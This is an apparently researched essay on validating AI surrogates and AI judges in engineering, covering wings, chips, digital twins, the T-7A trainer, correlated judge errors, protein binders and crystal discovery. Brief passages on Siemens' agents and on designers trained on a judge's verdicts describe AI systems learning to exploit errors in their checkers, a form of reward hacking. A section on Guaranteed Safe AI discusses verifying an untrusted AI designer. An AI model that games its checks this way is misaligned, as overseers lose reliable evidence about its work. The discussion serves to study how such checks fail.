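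A correction network trained on one wing may work quite well on similar wings. If the error comes mostly from bending, the correction should be smaller for a stiffer wing and larger for a longer one. The network can't adjust for this, because it learned the combined effect of bending, turbulence modelling and other sources of error on a single wing. Measuring two or three more wings with different stiffness would therefore be more useful than measuring the same wing at twenty more angles.

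### Chips that worked as predicted

Radio chips are a more favourable case, and engineers have built designs that a surrogate helped to find. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed the metal structures that filter, split and radiate signals on wireless chips. They divided each structure into a grid of up to 25 by 25 pixels. Each pixel can take two values, so the largest grid has about 10¹⁸⁸ possible patterns.

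*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes a neural network that learned from simulations to predict how signals pass through and radiate from a pattern. A search using the network started with 4,000 random patterns, kept those with predicted properties closest to the target, changed them at random and repeated the process. It produced a structure 0.3 mm wide in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The team fabricated a handful of the designs, and their measured performance was similar to the predictions.

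This is evidence that a surrogate can guide engineers to unusual designs that work. One member of the team said the designs ran counter to the usual rules of thumb. But "similar" is a loose standard, and a handful of chips is little evidence of how often such a search fails. The designs also differed less from the network's training examples, which used the same pixel grids, than from engineers' usual designs.

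The physics probably helped too, because Maxwell's equations describe these structures very accurately and simulating a chip requires nothing like a turbulence model. The remaining gap between simulation and object comes mostly from uncertainty about the materials and small manufacturing errors. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* reports comparable success by another group, which designed, built and tested three thin patterned sheets that filter, limit or absorb radio waves. Chips and patterned sheets also have the advantage that, like proteins and crystals, they can be made and tested in a laboratory.

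Many papers on surrogate-guided design check the result only against a solver, which is a weaker test than measuring a built device. In *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026), the surrogate predicted that one antenna would resonate at 22.7 GHz, and a full electromagnetic simulation also gave 22.7 GHz. For three of the four antennas, the two frequencies differed by less than 0.2 GHz. These figures show a small surrogate error, but they would be the same if the simulation had used the wrong material properties and the real antenna resonated at a different frequency.

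### Building evidence from parts to the whole

Engineers can't test a whole airliner as easily as a chip, so they build up evidence in stages. For a new wing, they might pull small samples of its material until the samples break, then bend a single spar, then load a complete wing, and finally fly the aircraft. At each stage they predict the result before the test, compare the prediction with the measurement, and apply what they learn to the simulation for the next stage.

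Tests of small parts take less time and money, so engineers can repeat them, and each one isolates a few effects. If the material samples behave as predicted but the spar bends 10% too far, the fault is probably in the joints or the geometry, not the material data. A test of the whole aircraft could show that something was wrong without showing where. Tests of large subsystems fall between these two. NASA (2026), for example, reported running a series of tests on a new long, thin, lightweight wing to find its structural limits, without needing a finished aircraft.

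This approach suits new designs because their parts are often more familiar than the whole. A blended-wing aircraft can use well-known materials and engines, and evidence from earlier aircraft applies directly to those parts. The team can then concentrate its tests on what is new.

But evidence about parts doesn't cover how they interact. The bending wing in the tunnel is a mild example, since good structural and flow models would not have predicted the effect if engineers had run them separately. Flutter is a dangerous one. As a wing bends and twists, the air forces on it change, and at high enough speed the changed forces can amplify the motion until the wing breaks. Engineers could predict the flow over a rigid wing and the wing's vibration in still air very accurately and still miss flutter. Some tests of the complete aircraft are therefore unavoidable, and they are the last and most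 expensive tests.

### What a digital twin does

Once an object exists, measurements from it can narrow the gap between that particular object and its simulation, and a digital twin is a way to do this continuously. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires a twin to make predictions that go beyond the available data and help people make decisions. It also requires information to flow in both directions between the twin and the object, and many simulations don't meet these two requirements.

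For an aircraft wing, one cycle could go like this:

1. **Measure.** Sensors record that the wing tip rises 2.12 metres under a known load. The measurement has a standard error of 0.05 metres.
2. **Update.** The simulation had predicted 2.00 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10 because individual wings differ. The twin combines the two figures.
3. **Predict.** The twin uses the updated stiffness to calculate the stresses on future flights and how fast cracks may grow.
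4. **Decide.** The operator brings an inspection forward or restricts some manoeuvres. The inspection then provides new measurements, and the cycle starts again.

If the errors follow bell curves, the update in the second step is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = σ²_old / (σ²_old + σ²_meas)

Here K is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8, so the estimate moves four-fifths of the way to the measurement, from 2.00 to about 2.10 metres. Its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.045 metres. Real digital twins update many quantities at once and may need thousands of simulation runs between flights, so a fast surrogate is useful.

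Before the first wing exists, there is no measurement to put into the formula. The estimate stays at 2.00 metres and the uncertainty at 0.10. The 0.10 comes from experience with other wings, so it may be far too small for a new kind. Engineers can build the software and install the sensors in advance, but until the first measurement they have an ordinary simulation. They can update it with data from older aircraft, but they then face the same problem as the glider team, because a correction that is right for every wing measured so far may be wrong for a new kind.

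A twin of an existing aircraft has limits too. A year of data from level flight contains little information about stall. Updating the twin can also hide an error. If the wing tip rises higher than predicted because the air forces are larger than the simulation assumed, a twin that adjusts only the wing's stiffness will match the deflection but miscalculate the stress. Engineers therefore have to keep validating the twin as the aircraft ages and as they use the twin for new decisions.

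There is little evidence so far that digital twins succeed in practice. Willcox and Segundo's summary of the National Academies' findings, *The role of computational science in digital twins*, says that "the publicity currently outweighs the evidence base of success". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for full digital twins in 48 military programmes. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that four programmes were developing or planning a twin that met GAO's criteria, and all four were still working out how to do so. Another four planned twins without real-time data, which GAO regards as essential.

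One of the first four, the Navy's MQ-25 drone, has a twin that receives data from manufacturers every three months, though the Navy plans to automate this. The Army decided against a twin for a hypersonic missile system because it plans only three missile batteries. GAO replied that twins can also save effort during maintenance. Both arguments have some merit, but a small fleet provides fewer objects to supply the twin with data and fewer over which to spread its cost.

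### The T-7A trainer

The most prominent test of broader claims for digital design is the T-7A Red Hawk, a jet trainer that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab for the US Air Force. Boeing won the contract in 2018 with an unusually low bid. Aviation Week reported that Boeing was confident of making a profit mainly because of what it called the US aerospace industry's most extensive use of model-based engineering in design. Model-based engineering replaces paper drawings with a digital model as the common reference. It is broader than simulation, and there is no sign that a learned surrogate was used to evaluate the aircraft.

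Some of the promised benefits did appear. Suppliers could drill holes so precisely that workers no longer had to drill them during assembly. Boeing told the auditors that this cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80% and raised production quality by 50%, according to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023). These are Boeing's own figures, but a precise digital model should be good at making parts fit together.

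The aircraft was nevertheless late, and people have blamed digital design for delays that had little to do with it. The auditors' findings from 2023 fall into several groups:

| Problem | What the auditors found | Was a prediction at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight at high angles of attack | Unexpected airflow caused unwanted wing movement | Yes, although wind-tunnel tests have trouble with such conditions too |
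| Escape system | Blast pressure could cause concussion in over 20% of ejections, against a limit of 5% | Possibly, since there were few data or methods for predicting such injuries |
| Test flights | Boeing flew 42% of 794 planned flights | No; the causes were weather, maintenance and operations |
| Parts list | Boeing had supplied about a third of it, over three years late | No |
| Training simulators | Projectors had faulty pixels | No; the cause was mainly how the prototypes were made |

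The first row shows the clearest failure of prediction, and it occurred far from cruise conditions, where solvers are known to be less reliable. An engineer on the programme told GAO that neither computer models nor wind tunnels easily predict an aircraft's behaviour in those conditions. The engineers expected to fix the problem with new flight software instead of a new wing.

The escape system is harder to classify. The canopy has to shatter, the seat has to leave the aircraft and the parachute has to open in exactly the right order, so tests of separate parts can miss problems in how they interact. In some tests, large pieces of the canopy stuck to the dummies as they went through it. But the Air Force had also tightened its injury standard in 2016. More than 15 months passed between two tests, partly because the Air Force and Boeing disagreed about how to apply that standard, a dispute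 that even a perfect simulation would not have settled.

A bird-strike test exposed another problem. Aviation Week reports that after engineers fired a thawed four-pound chicken at the cockpit, Boeing replaced most of an aluminium arch in the canopy with titanium and strengthened the blast shield. This shows that engineers were still finding important weaknesses in physical tests, though it doesn't by itself prove that a simulation failed, since they run such tests to find weaknesses.

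GAO measured the delay of nearly ten years from a plan of about 2010 to have the T-7A in service in 2017, a year before the Air Force awarded the contract. At the time of that audit, the aircraft was expected to enter service ten months later than the schedule set in 2018. The schedule has since slipped much further. MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026) reports that the decision on full-rate production, originally due in September 2025, has moved to January 2029.

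GAO attributes the latest delays to extra engineering analysis, a shortage of maintenance staff and spare parts, and software that took longer than expected. Better simulation might have helped with the engineering analysis and perhaps the software. The T-7A program uses a digital model but has no digital twin and no plans for one. GAO argues that a twin could give the Air Force test data in time for its production decisions. That is plausible now that the aircraft flies, but no twin could have captured the airflow at high angles of attack before an aircraft had flown at those angles.

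In 2023 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, called the promise of digital design "over-hyped". He considered digital engineering much more efficient than moving piles of documents around, but said that it would never replace testing (Defense One, 2023). The T-7A supports this moderate view better than the claim that digital design failed. It is good evidence that faster design shortens only part of a programme, though it reveals little about how accurate simulation is in ordinary flight.

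It also shows that a physical test can fall outside the application domain. Boeing flew two prototypes as early as 2016, and flying them revealed some problems years before the later aircraft could have. Yet the Pentagon's testing office won't use their data in its final evaluation. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* explains that the prototypes are substantially different from the five test aircraft that followed. The office expects that much of the remaining testing, including more flights at high angles of attack, could lead to further changes to the software and flight controls. The Air Force approved the first 14 production aircraft in April 2026, two years before most development testing is due to end, so it may have to modify aircraft that Boeing has already built.

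## When AI systems both propose and judge a design

A judge can catch a designer's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. When AI systems do both jobs, they often share training data, software or instructions, so they tend to be wrong about the same designs. A judge with a low average error rate may then pass many of the flawed designs it receives. Solvers and physical tests can expose most of these shared errors, but they can't supply a requirement that everyone forgot.

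### Four sources of shared error

In the simplest case, one model both proposes and judges the design. An optimizer that searches against a surrogate returns a wing because the surrogate scores it highly. Evaluating the wing again with the same surrogate gives the same score and no new evidence. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* proves that a search can certify the wrong design if it treats the surrogate's predictions as measurements.

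A second model is a less useful check on the first if both learned from the same data. Suppose one team trains a network to generate wings and another trains one to judge them, both on the SuperWing dataset, which omits wings for which the solver returned no result. The generator may propose such wings, and the judging network has had no examples from which to learn to score them lower.

Two networks trained on entirely different wings can still learn the same errors if the same solver generated both training sets. Rerunning that solver on the final design, as the glider team did, won't reveal those errors.

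The designer and the judge may also work from the same faulty specification, as happened with ShapeBench's drooping cars. The task didn't rule out such shapes, so the cars could have passed even a wind-tunnel test of their drag.

Each source of error therefore needs a different check. A second model may expose errors peculiar to the first, a solver run can expose errors from gaps in the training data, and a physical measurement can expose errors in the solver. Finding a missing requirement usually takes a person who knows what the product is for, or a test that resembles real use.

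### What a shared blind spot does to the error rate

Suppose 10% of an AI system's designs have a serious flaw, and tests show that a judge misses 5% of flaws. If the judge's misses are unrelated to how the designer errs, 0.5% of all designs will be flawed and still pass.

Now suppose half of the flaws lie in a blind spot that the designer and the judge share, perhaps because neither had examples of separated flow, and the judge misses 60% of the flaws there. The share of all designs that are flawed and pass becomes

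0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0325

That is 3.25%, or about one design in 31. The team may not notice the difference, because the judge's 5% miss rate can be correct for the flaws in its test set. If those flaws came from human engineers, for example, the team learns little from the test about how often the judge misses the flaws this designer produces.

The same problem arises when a team adds a second judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two judges both accept a false claim:

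both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each judge accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will get past both judges. That rises to about 2.5% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 5% if the weaker judge repeats every error of the better one. The judges' individual error rates are the same in all three cases, so someone has to measure how often both accept the same false claim.

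### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before they had AI judges. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result most of the programs agree on. If three programs each failed once in a thousand cases and their failures were independent, two or more would fail on the same case only about three times in a million.

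Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had tested heavily.

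Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the first analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so separate teaching hadn't prevented them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to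 correct.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. The original paper claimed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

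The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Many agents, across all three programming languages, computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. The paper's introduction attributes most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a mistake about a clear instruction. An ambiguous rule for comparing angles did cause some other failures.

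Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed failures that occurred in only one of the three programs, but not those shared by at least two.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similarly modest gains on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same language model.

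A gain of that size may be worthwhile for screening designs, but accepting a safety-critical design requires much stronger evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. A million tests would almost certainly show no joint failure whether two programs failed together once in a billion cases or once in a hundred million.

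### Language models as judges

Language models increasingly grade other language models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing 349 of them on 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choices would have matched about 13% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Chance is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people would probably exceed it too.

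The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so progress may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

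Adding more judges brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is roughly

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

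These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But models' errors also correlate strongly in forecasting, where events determine the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

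Averages over pairs of models can also hide how often all the models are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that when every model answers a question wrongly, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. In open-ended mathematics and code, estimates based on pairwise correlations put the share of such questions too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

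Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce shared errors in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to label claims as true or false from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula above, a small rise in either judge's own error rate easily outweighs a small drop in correlation.

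Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. If both models label both statements as true, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The test could also be used on language models that compare two designs, by asking whether A has less drag than B and then whether B has less drag than A. It can't find errors in a surrogate that gives each wing one drag figure, because that surrogate's rankings of two wings are always consistent, even when they are wrong.

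None of these studies tested physical predictions, so their numbers don't apply to surrogates for wings or crashes. But the same cause probably affects those surrogates, since they often share training data too, and the members of an ensemble make many of the same mistakes.

### Proteins that laboratories tested

Protein design provides a much more direct test, since AI models both generate and judge the designs and laboratories then check large numbers of them. The usual goal is a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell. A generator proposes an amino acid sequence. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts how the sequence will fold and attach to the target, and produces a confidence score. Designers send a sequence to the laboratory only if the predicted structure matches the intended one and the score is high.

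At first, the system that judged designs was very different from the one that proposed them. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, researchers designed binders with Rosetta, a program based on physical energy formulas, and tested about 80,000 of them against four targets, choosing some by physical criteria and others with AlphaFold2. Al-Janabi reports in *Deep learning improves de novo protein-binder design* that adding the learned models improved the success rate nearly tenfold over the original method. A learned model can evidently catch many of the errors that a physics-based design program makes.

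Newer methods also use the structure predictor to create the design. BindCraft starts from a random sequence and changes it repeatedly to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that it will bind. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that BindCraft then checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on protein complexes. This removes some of the overlap between designer and judge, though both versions have much the same architecture and were trained on many of the same structures. BindCraft still works well in the laboratory. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates of 10% to 100%, so a judge can be useful even when it comes from the same model family as the designer.

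Success rates computed without a laboratory are hard to interpret when AI systems both propose and judge the designs. In *AlphaDesign*, AlphaFold guided the design of short binders and then helped to grade them, and 39.1% met the usual computational standard. The binders did better by this standard than designs from a rival method, RFdiffusion, for all targets but one, but the comparison favoured them because AlphaFold had not shaped the RFdiffusion designs. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, the first round of designs had high AlphaFold2 confidence and predicted structures close to the intended ones, yet did poorly in the laboratory.

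One antibody design shows how checking designs with a different model can help. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a small antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19 that folded correctly and attached to the right place, but in the wrong orientation. The team had filtered its designs with a version of RoseTTAFold2, a relative of the network from which RFdiffusion was built. AlphaFold3, released later, correctly predicted the orientation seen in the experiment, so it would have rejected the design. This is one case examined in hindsight, and AlphaFold3 may have succeeded as much because it predicts antibodies more accurately as because it is independent of the design model.

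*RosettaSearch* (2026) describes a method for improving protein sequences that uses RosettaFold3 to guide the search. It also scores the final designs with a different predictor, Chai-1, because scores from RosettaFold3 alone could be inflated. The second score is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because structure predictors are all trained largely on the same public archive of measured structures.

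*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors as judges on a large set of older designs that laboratories had already tested for binding. No predictor was best for every target. When each predictor selected its top 1% of designs, the selections contained largely different sets of true binders, and few binders appeared in all of them. It is encouraging that the predictors missed different binders, but a team that accepts only designs selected by every predictor will discard most of the good ones.

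Surrogates also make serious errors by accepting designs that fail. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* notes that a widely used test based on AlphaFold3 passes many designs that don't bind. The review *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) reports that AlphaFold and two other models had only a moderate ability to tell successful single-protein designs from failed ones.

The largest test of an AI agent in both roles is Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Two Claude models received a list of targets, instructions and a computing budget. They chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available design programs, used structure predictors to improve the candidates and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing their ranks.

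Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Of the 43 designs Claude ranked first, 21 (49%) did. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the laboratories worked independently, and the paper's figures include the failed campaigns.

The judge here averaged the scores of three predictors from two families. On 3,532 earlier designs with known laboratory results, this combined score ranked binders above non-binders better than AlphaFold3 did, with an average precision of 0.66 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The best single predictor reached 0.62, so most of the advantage over AlphaFold3 came from better predictors and the rest from combining them.

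These results are excellent for screening, since a laboratory that tests 30 designs per target will usually find several that work. But about half of even the top-ranked designs failed, so the results would be a poor basis for accepting a design. The laboratories also tested almost none of the designs that Claude discarded, so nobody knows how many good binders it rejected.

### Machine-ranked crystals

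Two projects on new materials led to a sharper dispute. In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, which uses neural networks to pick promising crystals from a vast number of candidates. A solver based on density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, then computed the energy of each crystal they picked, and the results were added to the training data. By the end, the solver confirmed more than 80% of the picks as stable, and the project listed about 380,000 new stable crystals. The same kind of solver had produced the training data, so the 80% measures how well the networks predict the solver's results, not how many of the crystals a chemist could make.

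Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They chose targets that calculations predicted to be stable, and machine-learning software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations were based on ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions, and the software searched the patterns for those same structures. The prediction and the check therefore shared an assumption, even though the samples were made in a real laboratory.

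Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Cheetham and Seshadri, who studied GNoME's list in 2024, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to hundreds of predicted crystals that other laboratories had made independently.

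The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a crystal can be stable without being useful or especially new. But the critics have the stronger case on the A-Lab's central claim, because the lab's software did not reliably identify the substances the lab made.

### A judge with different errors

Critics of AI judges sometimes demand complete independence, which no judge has. A more reasonable standard is that the judge should err on different designs from the designer. It need not even be more accurate. In the earlier example, half of the flaws lay in a shared blind spot. Suppose a team can also use a cruder judge that misses 20% of all flaws but has no blind spot:

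| Who must accept the design | Misses in the blind spot | Misses elsewhere | Flawed designs accepted, as a share of all designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the shared blind spot | 60% | 5% | 3.25% |
| Cruder judge with different errors | 20% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Both judges | 12% | 1% | 0.65% |

The cruder judge misses four times as many ordinary flaws, yet it lets through fewer flawed designs overall. Using both judges lets through a fifth as many flawed designs as using the first alone. The last row is based on the assumption that the two judges' misses are independent within each group of flaws. However, a second judge will also reject some sound designs.

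This is a strong argument, and the antibody design illustrates it, but it is hard to find out whether two judges err differently. Architecture 2.0's *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a textbook chapter on designing computer hardware with AI, warns that different names or prompts don't make components independent, and that a checker with the designer's blind spots doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Independence depends on whether the components share training data, a model family, an objective, tools or sources of evidence.

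Training the judge and the designer on different data is one way to give them different errors. A team could train the judge on results from a different solver and turbulence model, or correct it with wind-tunnel measurements that the designer has never used. Designs on which the two disagree then deserve a closer look. This may not help much for a new kind of aircraft, since every available dataset may lack wings like its own.

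A conventional solver is usually a better choice for the final candidates. It isn't trained on examples, so gaps in a training set can't skew its results. The coupled method of Lei and colleagues has the same advantage.

Adversarial tests can reveal errors that the proposing and judging systems share. A third system searches for designs that the judge will wrongly approve, for instance where two surrogates disagree most, and a solver checks each one. Teams can then add the failures to the judge's training data. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence about the judge than one that does, because the third system may share the same errors. Teams should therefore also test some designs devised by people or produced by simple random changes.

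A judging model whose errors initially differ from the designing model's can lose that independence through use. If a team trains the designer on the judge's verdicts, the designer learns to produce whatever the judge approves, including designs it approves by mistake. Over time, more of the designs will be ones the judge gets wrong. The team can guard against this by keeping one check out of the training loop and using it rarely.

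### Deferring to physics engines or to proofs

Chip designers are now trying the solver-based approach with AI agents. A July 2026 Siemens article, *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, describes agents for electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to design chips and circuit boards. The agents plan the work and run the tools. Conventional physics-based programs check each step before the next one begins, and their results take precedence over the agents' judgment.

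In Siemens's example, an engineer asks an agent to work out how a library of standard circuit components behaves across variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature, and to fix any problems itself while the engineer sleeps. Siemens says a job that once took weeks now takes days. The article is marketing and doesn't report how many faulty results got past the checks, so it is evidence of how the system works but not of its reliability.

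The arrangement deals well with two of the four sources of shared error, because the agent doesn't grade its own work and the physics programs didn't learn from its training data. Siemens calls these programs deterministic, which means only that they give the same answer every time, even if a poor transistor model makes that answer wrong. The agents learn from experience, and if the programs' results serve as the reward, training will favour any design or setting that exploits an error in the programs. The programs also can't detect that the engineer asked for the wrong voltage range.

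Chips are a favourable case because manufacturers have spent decades comparing these programs with finished products. An equivalent system for aircraft would have to use CFD, which is less reliable away from cruise conditions, and would lose most of a surrogate's speed.

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), would replace individual checks with proofs. The proposed system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions or designs affect the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system's output meets the specification according to the world model.

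With Siemens' approach, a solver might find that the loads on a wing are acceptable at 20 combinations of speed and angle, but the combinations in between would remain unchecked. A proof could cover every combination within a stated range. The designer could be a completely untrusted AI system, because a false proof would fail the check however persuasive the design looked.

The proposal is still at the research stage. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on it through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that computers can check. This makes the verifier more practical, but it doesn't provide a world model of turbulent air or crumpling metal.

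The main objection is that a proof shows only that a design is safe in the world the world model describes, so someone still has to validate that model against the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by quality and place learned black-box simulators, which include most surrogates, near the bottom. They prefer models that human experts can inspect.

A world model can also include a margin for its errors, so that the proof covers a range of drag or stress values. Engineers can then monitor the finished product and restrict its use if measurements fall outside that range. Both measures help, but setting the margin for a new design is as hard as estimating its model discrepancy. If the world model leaves out wing bending, for example, the proof doesn't cover wings that bend.

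## Auditing a surrogate on the designs it selects

The most direct way to learn how often a surrogate over-rates the designs it selects is to test those designs, because its error rate on random designs can be far higher or far lower. A surrogate may over-rate only a few random designs and yet over-rate every design it selects. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, published by Shuangxiu Ma and Wenhe Zhao of Ohio State University in August 2026, presents an audit of this kind with a proven guarantee. If a reference evaluation finds no serious over-rating in about 300 consecutive picks, engineers can be 95% confident that the surrogate will seriously over-rate at most 1% of its later picks. The guarantee applies only to the trained surrogate and the kind of search that were audited. Running that many evaluations is feasible with most solvers, but not with physical tests of aircraft or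 reactors.

### A near-perfect R² and the worst possible choice

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate wings, half with a lift-to-drag ratio of 30 and half with a ratio of 20. A surrogate predicts all of them exactly, except for one poor wing that it rates at 31. The squared error is 11², or 121. The squared differences of the true values from their average add up to 10,000 × 5², or 250,000. So

R² = 1 − 121/250,000 = 0.9995

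An optimizer picks the wing rated at 31, which is as bad as any in the set. With more wings, R² comes even closer to 1, but the choice stays just as bad. A surrogate with a very low R² can also lead to the right choice. If two wings have ratios of 20 and 30 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 100, R² is −105, but the optimizer picks the better wing.

Ma and Zhao prove both points in general and give the condition that matters. A surrogate's pick is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never ranks two designs in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than ε. If it misranks such a pair, it fails on a pool of just those two designs. Conversely, if it fails on any pool, it must have ranked its pick and the pool's best design in the wrong order, and their true values differ by more than ε.

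Engineers cannot check every pair of designs that a surrogate compares. When measurements are noisy, confirming that the surrogate correctly ranked two designs with similar performance takes about as many measurements as comparing them without it. Engineers can therefore save measurements only by testing the surrogate once and relying on the result for many later choices.

### Predictions as proposals, not as evidence

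The framework's central rule is that a team must rely only on reference evaluations when it eliminates a design, stops the search or reports a performance figure. The team can use a surrogate's predictions in any way it likes to decide what to try next, and can even train another surrogate on them. A bad surrogate then wastes evaluations, but it can't make the conclusions wrong more often than the chosen confidence level allows.

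In a small example without the rule, two wings have true ratios of 20 and 30, and the surrogate swaps them. A search program treats each prediction as a measurement and, after k of them, gives the average an error bar of 10/√k. It queries the surrogate about both wings in every round and always gets the same two predictions, so the error bars shrink although the repeats add no information. After five rounds, the program has the worse wing at 30 ± 4.5 and the better one at 20 ± 4.5. The error bars no longer overlap, so it certifies the worse wing without running the solver.

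Ma and Zhao use the same construction with general numbers. Few engineers would knowingly count one prediction five times, but they could do so by accident if a program stores predicted and simulated results in one database without marking which is which. The proof does not rule out conclusions based on conformal intervals, whose width comes from reference evaluations.

In one test, Ma and Zhao searched for good settings for a machine-learning program. A search guided by a sound surrogate reached the target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. A surrogate trained only on the worse half of the settings made the search slower than random for most of its budget, but the recommendations were still based on real evaluations. When they trusted that surrogate without checking, it predicted a score of 0.43, but the settings it picked scored 0.34.

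### The audit, step by step

1. Fix the surrogate, the method that generates candidates and the number of candidates in a pool. Decide how large an over-prediction counts as a failure.
2. Generate a new pool.
3. Let the surrogate pick the candidate with the best predicted score.
4. Run the reference evaluation on that candidate only, and record whether the surrogate failed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

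If the surrogate fails on a fraction q of its picks, the chance of n rounds without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1% and n at 299, this is just under 5%. A surrogate that fails 1% of the time or more is therefore unlikely to get through 299 rounds without a failure. A team that wants to allow for one failure has to plan 473 rounds. The last column below uses WingBench's average of 30.4 core-hours per CFD evaluation:

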